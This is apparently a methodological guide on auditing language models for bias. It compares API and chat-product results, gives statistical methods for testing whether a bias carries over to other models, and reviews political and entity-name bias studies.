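Most of these benchmark questions have short, fixed answers, whereas long conversations give the product more chances to affect the result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Kimi K2, another model, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations used 14 opening messages and two models, through both the API and the chat interface.

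Two research assistants marked each answer for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The average totals per answer were:

| | Harmful, API | Harmful, chat | Helpful, API | Helpful, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

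ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in chat. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in chat, but with 14 conversations each through the API and in chat, that difference could be due to chance. Harmful behaviour fell by 85% between the two models through the API and by 69% in chat, so someone who tested only the API would have overestimated the improvement in chat.

The difference is surprising because OpenAI's documentation describes both API versions as the ones used in ChatGPT. Routing may explain it. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the API does this. They couldn't test the explanation because the API gives researchers no access to the router.

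The date of the test mattered at least as much as the route. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the same 14 openings. By October, the helpful behaviour was far more common. If the researchers had compared August's API results with October's chat results, they would have mistaken a change over time for an effect of the route.

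*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a similar shift when it scored how far models validated a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In another round of tests, its API score was still about 75, but its web average was 5.5. The direction of the gap also varied by model. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher on the web.

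An API finding about the substance of a model's answers, such as which medical tests it recommends, may be more likely to hold in chat than one about their style, such as tone. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 asked patients for more information in 76% of chat answers and 54% of API answers, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% of chat answers and 77% of API answers. The medical content differed much less. They measured its overlap as the number of diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts that two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-5.3, the overlap was 0.615 between chat and API answers, compared with 0.653 between repeated answers by the same route.

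Web search is a harder case because the sources themselves change. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times by each route. They used the same overlap measure for the websites that each answer displayed:

| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Two chat answers to the same question | 26.0% | 29.8% |
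| Two API answers to the same question | 37.9% | 43.0% |

Chat and API answers differ partly because of ordinary variation, since even two chat answers had few websites in common. But the API also displayed different kinds of source from the chat version. ChatGPT's chat version relied mainly on editorial and review sites, while its API displayed more manufacturers' sites. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its chat version to display YouTube. An auditor using ChatGPT's API could therefore report a bias towards manufacturers that is much weaker in the chat answers shoppers see.

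Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared only the sources between the API and the chatbot, so the recommended products may agree more closely than the sources did. The models may also have differed. The logged-out ChatGPT page didn't identify its model. When asked, the chatbot named GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers couldn't verify this.

Search also weakens the argument that models trained on similar text will share a bias. A search tool retrieves pages when the user asks a question, so a bias in those pages needn't come from pretraining. The chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had only 5.4% of their displayed websites in common for the same question, so two companies could train on much the same web pages and still show shoppers very different ones.

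### A bias that depends on memory

Some biases can't appear in a plain API test because they depend on information about the user, such as a name, that the request doesn't include. ChatGPT's Memory feature can store a user's name and supply it in later conversations, and users can also describe themselves in a setting called Custom Instructions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which used OpenAI's private chat data, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

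The researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the users had different names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. It didn't know which answer had gone to which name. The score subtracts the reverse cases:

H = P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair fits it with the genders swapped)

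Suppose everyone who asks for a project idea is equally likely to get one about education or one about engineering. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens. The score is zero, as it should be, because the name made no difference.

In a random sample of chats, every model scored below 0.1%. The score was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. Stories were slightly more likely to have a main character of the user's apparent gender. The gender scores are fairly reliable, since GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names.

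The researchers also varied how GPT-4o mini received the name. Across 66 kinds of task, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, so the size of the bias in the same model depended on how the product supplied the name.

A finding of name bias in one company's chatbot is hard to extend to other companies because chatbots differ in whether they collect users' names. Inflection's chatbot Pi asked every user for a first name, so a name bias could have affected all of its conversations. A chatbot that stores no names would show the bias only when users mention their names, even if its model had learned the same associations from the web.

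Eloundou and colleagues published the system messages that OpenAI used for Custom Instructions, so outside researchers can simulate a user profile through the API. But their study suggests that such simulations would underestimate the effect of Memory by about half. Real profiles can also contain much more than a name. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and didn't recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

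### Choosing which route to test

The right route depends on the claim the auditor wants to make:

| Claim | What to test |
|---|---|
| Developers who connect to this model get biased answers | The API at default settings |
| Two companies' models have similar biases | Both APIs with matched settings |
| People who use this chatbot see the bias | The chat product, in new chats with personalisation off |
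| The chatbot treats users differently because of what it has stored | The chat product, using test accounts with memory on |
| The public sees the bias in several companies' chatbots | Each company's chat product |

Testing the chat product is slow. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy each message by hand, which kept the study to 56 conversations. Wang and colleagues automated the work but limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours, to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their bot detection. At that rate, gathering the 52,000 texts that Lee and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 would take about 43 days nonstop. Automation can also change the test by accident. One site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the researchers had their software enter the text another way.

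Wang and colleagues warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its website, even for research. An auditor should check the terms before starting, and may need to ask for permission or collect a smaller sample by hand.

Researchers' access to ChatGPT may improve in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The designation brings independent audits and data access for researchers, but this access may not include a way to send thousands of prompts to the chat product. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require an API that reproduces what consumers use.

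Until then, a reasonable compromise is to run the full audit through the API and send a random sample of the same prompts through the chat product at the same time. With 600 prompts, half for each of two groups, the margin of error on a gap between the groups is about 8 percentage points when approval rates are near 50%. At Wang and colleagues' pace, this takes 12 hours. A sample of this size is enough to confirm a 20-point gap but not to distinguish a 10-point gap from a 5-point one. Cutting the margin to 3 points takes about 4,300 prompts, or three and a half days. If the auditor can't run even the small sample, the report should name the API model it tested and make no claim about the chatbot.

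## How to test whether other models share the bias

The direct way to find out whether other models share a bias is to give them the same test. Sending the prompts is usually the easy part. Most of the work goes into decisions that the auditor should make, and write down, before seeing any results:

1. State the claim: that other models have a bias at all, or that theirs has the same direction, pattern or size.
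2. Choose the models.
3. Fix the prompts and settings.
4. Choose a measure of agreement.
5. Set a baseline, the agreement two models would show without sharing the bias.
6. Run the test, with repeated runs of each model.
7. Word the conclusion so that it covers only what the test measured.

### Deciding what would count as transfer

Suppose a chatbot rated identical job applications 8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when they had men's names rather than women's. To claim that the direction of this bias holds in another model, an auditor might require that model to rate the men higher by more than the noise in its answers. To claim that the size holds too, the auditor might require a gap between 4 and 12 points. An auditor who set these limits only after seeing the second model's gap could call almost any result a success.

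The auditor should also name the main comparison in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this before sending 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about two false findings even if no model were biased. An auditor who chose the main comparison afterwards could pick one of them.

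An auditor who finds no bias has to show that the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their data and checked that their method recovered them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends reporting a noise floor, meaning how much a model's scores vary when nothing relevant has changed, and a minimum detectable effect. For paired prompts, a common approximation is

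minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and *n* is the number of pairs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If *s* is 20 points, 400 pairs can detect a gap of about 2.8 points. Finding nothing would then be good evidence against an 8-point gap but would say little about a 2-point one.

The pain study found no measurable disparity in the open models it audited, but it cites other work that found bias in the same model families, by name in fill-in-the-blank tasks and by language in recruitment. Its null result therefore applies only to the task it tested, and an auditor who finds no gap in a second model should limit the conclusion in the same way.

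### Choosing the models

Which models to test depends on what "other models" means. For a claim about commercial chatbots, the auditor needs models from as many of the relevant developers as possible, so testing one model from each of five developers is better than testing five from the same developer. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on moral judgments set in a nuclear apocalypse and found different and sometimes opposite gender biases. A study of only two of those models might have found agreement or disagreement, depending on which two were tested.

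Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend comparing models on their openness, size, training data, design, and fine-tuning. They advise starting with small, open models, mainly so that others can repeat the work. Nobody can withdraw or silently update a downloaded model.

Small open models are poor substitutes for the leading commercial ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and checked which mistakes they shared. The errors of leading commercial models had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another but only 0.07 with those of small open models. The study measured general errors of judgment, not social biases, but its results are a reason not to draw conclusions about GPT or Claude from tests of five small models.

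A good test panel has one current model from each developer that the claim covers, plus a few models for comparison. Running the original chatbot again shows whether the finding still holds. An open model with published training data lets others repeat at least part of the study. If the auditor believes that web text caused the bias, a model trained mostly on other material, such as books and public records, is especially useful, because finding the same bias there would count against that explanation. Stoltz and colleagues warn that people who compare models can pick ones that suit their argument, so the auditor should publish the list before running the test and report the results for every model on it.

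### Fixing the prompts and settings

Every model should get the same prompts, in both a matched run and a default run. But identical prompts can also make models agree for reasons other than the bias being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models' preference for the first candidate listed was as large as any demographic effect in the study. If an auditor always lists the man first, five models may all appear to favour men when they actually favour whoever comes first. Swapping the order in half the prompts removes this problem.

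Multiple-choice tests also need their answer options rotated, so that a preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a preference for an answer. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters instead of moving with the answers.

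Rating candidates one at a time may give a different result from ranking them side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reviews earlier audits of how models allocate jobs, money and other resources, and finds contradictory results even for the same models. Some of those audits showed a model one person at a time, and others showed several people in one prompt. An auditor should run the test in the original study's format to check the finding, and in at least one other format to check whether the finding depends on the format.

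The pain study recommends using several names per group, because a single name may also suggest an age or social class. It also recommends using the same random seed for both versions of a prompt, where the service allows it, to reduce the differences caused by chance. Ali's results suggest using a new seed for each pair, because a model's errors on different questions became related when all the questions in one pass shared a seed. The errors showed no detectable relation when each answer had its own random draw.

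The test also needs new prompts, since prompts that an auditor kept because they exposed a bias in the first model will probably show a smaller bias in any other model.

### Four measures of agreement

The **same-direction rate** is the share of items, such as occupations, policies or pairs of names, on which two models' gaps have the same sign. Chance agreement is often well above 50%. If two models each favour women in 80% of occupations, and which occupations those are is unrelated between the models, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. An observed rate of 70% would then be almost no evidence that the models share a pattern across occupations, though both clearly favour women overall.

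The **correlation of item-level effects** measures whether the items with large gaps in one model also have large gaps in the other. It suits claims about the pattern of bias across items, but it ignores the average gap. If model A favours men by 12, 8 and 4 points in three occupations and model B's gaps are 3, −1 and −5, the correlation is 1, even though A favours men by 8 points on average and B favours women by 1.

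Noise lowers this correlation. The highest value an auditor can expect, even for two models with identical biases, is roughly

highest expected correlation = √(R_A × R_B)

where R_A is the correlation between two separate runs of model A, and R_B is the same for model B. If both are 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between the models is as high as the data allow. Without the repeated runs, an auditor might wrongly report it as only moderate agreement.

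**Agreement when both err** applies to tests with right answers. It is the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number that both get wrong. If all wrong answers are equally likely, the chance level for a question with *m* options is 1/(m − 1). For the stereotype test BBQ, whose questions have three options, the chance level is 50%.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** (JSD) compares how two models spread their answers over several categories, as IssueBench does for stances on political issues. With *p* and *q* as the two models' shares in each category and *m* as the midpoint between them, it is

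JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

With logarithms in base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here are three invented models' stances on one policy:

| | Pro | Neutral | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

For A and B, the midpoints are 55%, 35% and 10%. A's sum is 0.0753 − 0.0667 + 0 = 0.0086, and B's is −0.0688 + 0.0771 + 0 = 0.0083. Their average is about 0.0085. The same calculation for A and C gives about 0.18.

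If model A supports a policy 10 percentage points more often than model B, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their answers can be only 0.0085, which looks like near-perfect agreement. JSD grows roughly with the square of the shift, so small shifts produce tiny values. It would also be the same if A and B changed places, so it doesn't show which model supports the policy more. An auditor should report the percentages next to it.

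Sampling noise can produce values of this size too. With three categories and 100 answers per model, two identical models would have a JSD of about 0.007 on average. Some statistical software reports the square root of JSD instead, which would turn 0.0085 into 0.092, so a report should specify the version used.

### Why agreement needs a baseline

A high agreement score is informative only when compared with the score that unbiased or unrelated models would get. The dispute over a prominent study of similarity between models is about this comparison.

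Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They tested over 70 models, reporting 25 in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real user requests. They scored each pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers from a single model were usually even more alike.

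Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, the similarity between answers paired at random from all requests. That similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request would easily score higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) proposed a stricter baseline, made up of pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one answer compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They found such pairs among the original answers of 43 models by using an algorithm to group similar answers to 50 requests and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 requests.

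| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by algorithm) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model (original study) | not given | 61% |

20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold that the original study used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so an effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it seemed, and that the published evidence doesn't establish an "Artificial Hivemind".

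The remaining effect is less useful for judging transfer than it looks. The 61% comes from comparing a model's answers with other answers by the same model, so it is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. The averages between different models start at 0.71, about the level for answers with different ideas.

The wording of the paper by Jiang and colleagues differs between versions. Schaeffer and colleagues quote one that says the time metaphors form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Another describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot and calls the random pairs "not a matched baseline". When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label the metaphors directly, the river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers agree strongly on one idea, but the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may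 simply reflect how people write.

Testing whether models' answers are more alike than people's requires human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) instead used prompts that volunteers had already answered. Across 390 prompts in 13 languages, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. An earlier study of creative tasks, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), also found models more alike than people, even after controlling for differences in how the answers were structured.

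The comparison by Davey and colleagues is evidence that the models are really similar, but how similar is uncertain. Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. The researchers checked that length didn't explain why a single model repeats itself, but they didn't repeat that check when comparing models. They also tested only open models.

The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures and put them all on one scale:

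N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within), where D_between is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, D_within is the distance between answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers. N is 1 when two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs. For the kind of similarity used in *Artificial Hivemind*, N was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It was 0.34 for BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.10 for the way answers end. Qiu and colleagues summarise this as models saying similar things in different words.

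None of these measures detects a social bias directly. Two recommendation letters can be almost identical even if one calls the candidate brilliant and the other calls her warm. A bias audit should therefore apply its baseline to the bias score. To test whether two models share a pattern across occupations, the auditor can shuffle the occupations in one model's results thousands of times and recalculate the correlation between the models each time. If the real correlation is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Repeated runs of each model set the other end of the scale by showing how much its own scores vary, as D_within does in the formula.

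### Shared mistakes

Researchers have also measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both err | Random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

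Models agreed more if they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Random choice is a weak baseline here, as random pairs were in *Artificial Hivemind*. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, and people choose them too. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right one will be marked as making the same error. The 60% figure therefore shows that models' mistakes are far from random, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training.

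Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a stricter baseline. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, so Kohli could estimate its difficulty from how much they disagreed. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average fell to 0.06. In this test at least, difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation.

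Forecasts are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

Some of the events had happened as early as 2019, so the models might have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were extremely confident and correct. Removing these questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter misses questions whose answer only one or two models had seen, and it removes questions that were simply easy.

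The calculation has a more serious problem, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. That is about the correlation Spiro found for the three models.

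Real forecasts aren't random, so this doesn't prove that the models' errors are unrelated, but the high correlations alone can't show a shared bias. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, which is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same calculation. Analysing the "yes" and "no" questions separately avoids the added correlation, because the value subtracted is then constant within each group. Kim and colleagues' résumé test has a similar weakness, because it subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings.

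Spiro's results on the direction of the bias are easier to use. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. That supports a shared direction, but the models all answered the same questions, so a set with unusually few "yes" outcomes would have raised all three overestimates.

### Why ten related models can count as one

Finding a bias in ten models sounds like ten pieces of evidence, but related models partly repeat one another. If *k* results vary equally and each pair has correlation *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

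effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent results. Ten models correlated at 0.8 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number could never count as more than 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Researchers have applied this formula to groups of models that grade or label text. "Frontier" here means the leading commercial models:

| Group | Size | Average error correlation | Effective number |
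|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompt styles each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from Google alone. *SynthAVE* (2026), however, found a higher correlation within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34) when it used 21 combinations of models and prompts to label products for online shops. Those 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

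These figures illustrate how quickly the effective number falls, but they concern mistakes in grading and labelling, so an auditor shouldn't copy them into a bias study. In a bias audit, the correlation has to measure how similar the models' biases are because of their shared origins. If ten models all come from Llama, finding the bias in all ten is good evidence about an eleventh Llama model but adds little evidence about Claude. The simplest solution is to average the results within each family, then count families.

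An auditor who gives the same 200 prompts to five models has 200 test items, not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a significance test that treated every model's vote as independent with one that used each test item once. On some tasks, up to 28% of the comparisons were significant only when every vote was treated as independent.

### From five vendors to a sixth

Suppose an auditor tests one model from each of five vendors and measures how many points higher each rates men's applications than women's. The gaps are 8, 6, 9, 1 and −2. The average is 4.4 points, and four of the five models favour men.

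The auditor now wants to say something about a sixth vendor. The right tool is a prediction interval, which gives a likely range for one new result:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The standard deviation of the five gaps, *s*, is 4.7. For a 95% interval with five results, *t* is 2.78. The margin is 2.78 × 4.7 × 1.095, or about 14.4 points, so the interval runs from about −10 to 19. The new vendor's model might strongly favour men, strongly favour women or show no gap. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 78% chance that it favours men.

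Auditors often report a confidence interval for the average instead, which here runs from −1.5 to 10.3. That interval estimates the average bias across all vendors of this kind, and it narrows as the auditor tests more vendors. With 20 vendors and the same mean and spread, it would run from 2.2 to 6.6, and the auditor could say confidently that models favour men on average. The prediction interval would still run from −5.7 to 14.5, because the bias itself varies between vendors.

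The calculation assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve and that the new vendor resembles a random draw from the same group. Five results are too few to check either assumption. If the five vendors all fine-tuned the same base model and the new vendor trained its own, the interval understates the uncertainty.

### Wording the result and deciding when to retest

The wording should name the task, the models, the dates and the type of claim. These invented examples could serve as templates:

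| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Strong: many unrelated developers, the same direction throughout, two prompt formats, and a prediction interval that excludes zero | "Between March and May 2026, models from all ten developers tested rated men's applications higher, by 4 to 9 points. The 95% prediction interval for another developer's model is 2 to 11 points." |
| Moderate: most developers agree, but the interval includes zero | "Models from four of five developers rated men's applications higher. Another developer's model probably does too, but it might show no gap or the opposite one." |
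| Weak: one chatbot, or several models from one family | "This chatbot rated men's applications 8 points higher. The audit tested no other developer's models, which may differ in the size or direction of any gap." |

If the test finds no gap in a second model, the write-up should state the smallest gap the test could have detected. "No gap larger than 3 points on this task" is more useful than "no bias".

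A result about current models can go out of date quickly. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Differences between the families changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them, even as each model's own answers became more alike on most measures. Two models that shared a pattern in 2024 may therefore no longer share it. Retesting may also become impossible. When Schaeffer and colleagues returned to their 15 commercial models to check one change of wording, they could test only 13 because the providers had retired the other two. An auditor should therefore save every answer along with the prompts and settings.

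The auditor should retest when a provider replaces the model behind a name, announces new post-training or changes a default setting, and before anyone relies on the finding for a decision about a newer model. The retest can start with 200 new pairs, which are enough to detect a change of about 6 points from an earlier run of the same size if the differences within pairs again have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the gap has changed by more than that, the auditor should rerun the full test on every model in the panel.

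## Political and issue bias compared across models

Studies that ask several models the same political questions seem to disagree about how similar the models are. In some, models from different companies take nearly the same stance on hundreds of issues. In others, even two models from one company have little in common. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared, which could be the side the models take, how strongly they take it, or whether they answer at all.

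### Writing about 212 issues

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured the stance models take when people ask for help with writing rather than for an opinion. They took political issues and writing requests from five collections of real chatbot conversations, and removed the issue from each request. For example, a request for a poem about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about ___", with the user's spelling mistake kept. This produced 212 issues and 3,916 requests. Combining each request with neutral, positive and negative wordings of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts.

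The researchers used 1,000 of the requests to test eight models from four families. They set the temperature to 1 and collected five answers per prompt, so each model wrote 5,000 texts about each neutrally worded issue. Llama 3.1 70B then sorted the texts into five stances, from only favourable to only critical, with a separate category for refusals.

A model had a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fell into the same category. Every model had one on more than 70% of the issues, from 156 of the 212 for Llama 3.1 8B to 180 for GPT-4o mini. These are the counts for the largest model in each family:

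| | Favourable | Neutral | Critical | No clear stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 32 |

The models also tended to take the same stance on the same issue. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between models with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1, and averaged it over all the issues. Models from the same family differed by less than 0.01. Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B differed the most, with an average of 0.02.

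An average JSD of 0.02 can come from small differences on every issue or larger differences on some issues. Two models would average about 0.02 if, on every issue, one wrote 60% favourable and 30% neutral texts and the other wrote 45% of each. They would also average about 0.02 if they matched exactly on 189 issues but, on the other 23, one was 60% favourable and the other only 20%. The issue-by-issue results rule out anything like the second case, because the largest models differed clearly on very few issues. The two biggest differences concerned China. Qwen was often neutral about internet restrictions there, while the others were critical, and it was mostly favourable about China's political system.

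Some of the agreement is unsurprising because 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, which any company would want its model to condemn. The wording of other issues may also have influenced the responses. GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral about topics such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", phrases that prompt a discussion of both sides. It was most favourable about topics such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which sound worth doing. People asked to write a blog post about helping the homeless would probably be favourable too. The low JSD shows that the models respond alike, but without human texts for comparison, it doesn't show that they share a distinctive bias.

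Röttger and colleagues compared the models' texts with the views of self-described Democrats and Republicans on 20 of the issues, using votes from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. For each party's votes and for the models' texts, they subtracted the share against each policy from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2.

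On ten of the issues, however, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the largest models of all four families scored clearly against it, with nearly identical results (−0.51 to −0.47). "Aligned with Democrats" therefore only roughly describes what the models share. The 20 issues also may not represent American politics as a whole, since the researchers used those that happened to match the website.

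The models differed more when the prompt told them which side to take. With positive wording, such as "capitalism being good", Qwen 2.5 7B wrote consistently favourable texts on 58% of issues and GPT-4o mini did so on 79%. Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused on 24 positively worded issues, and GPT-4o mini on five. Findings about a model's default output are therefore more likely to hold for other models than findings about how well it argues an assigned side.

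Röttger and colleagues chose these eight models in November 2024, so all of them are now two years old. The version published in April 2026 covers ten models from six families and again finds that the models have very similar biases and are all closer to Democrats.

### Changing only a name

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested how models judge text instead of how they write it. They gave models sentences that contained the answer and changed only the name of a politician, country or company. In one example, a country announces an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, 12 tasks and three languages, and produced about 1.9 billion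 data points.

For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the average score for all names from each name's score and divided the difference by the standard deviation. A positive result means the name attracted more favourable labels than the average name in the same sentences.

| Higher-scoring group | Score | Lower-scoring group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians | 0.040 | Right-wing and far-right politicians | −0.052 |
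| Female politicians | 0.075 | Male politicians | −0.019 |
| Western industrialised countries | 0.277 | Countries of the Global South | −0.053 |
| Western companies | 0.045 | Companies from the Global South | −0.023 |

These preferences kept their direction across model families, languages and prompt styles, but were less stable across tasks. Far-right politicians scored slightly above the others on leadership, and Israel scored above average on three tasks but far below average (−0.427) when the task was to detect breaches of international law. A bias found on one task may therefore be more likely to appear in another model on that task than in the same model on a different task.

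The preference scores were on average 0.203 from zero in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Larger models averaged 0.105 and smaller ones 0.076. Because the method rescales every sentence to the same spread, the scores measure how consistently a model favours a name, not how much difference the name makes. A model that raises Sweden's chance of a "credible" label from 2% to 3% in every sentence could score as high as one that raises it from 20% to 80%.

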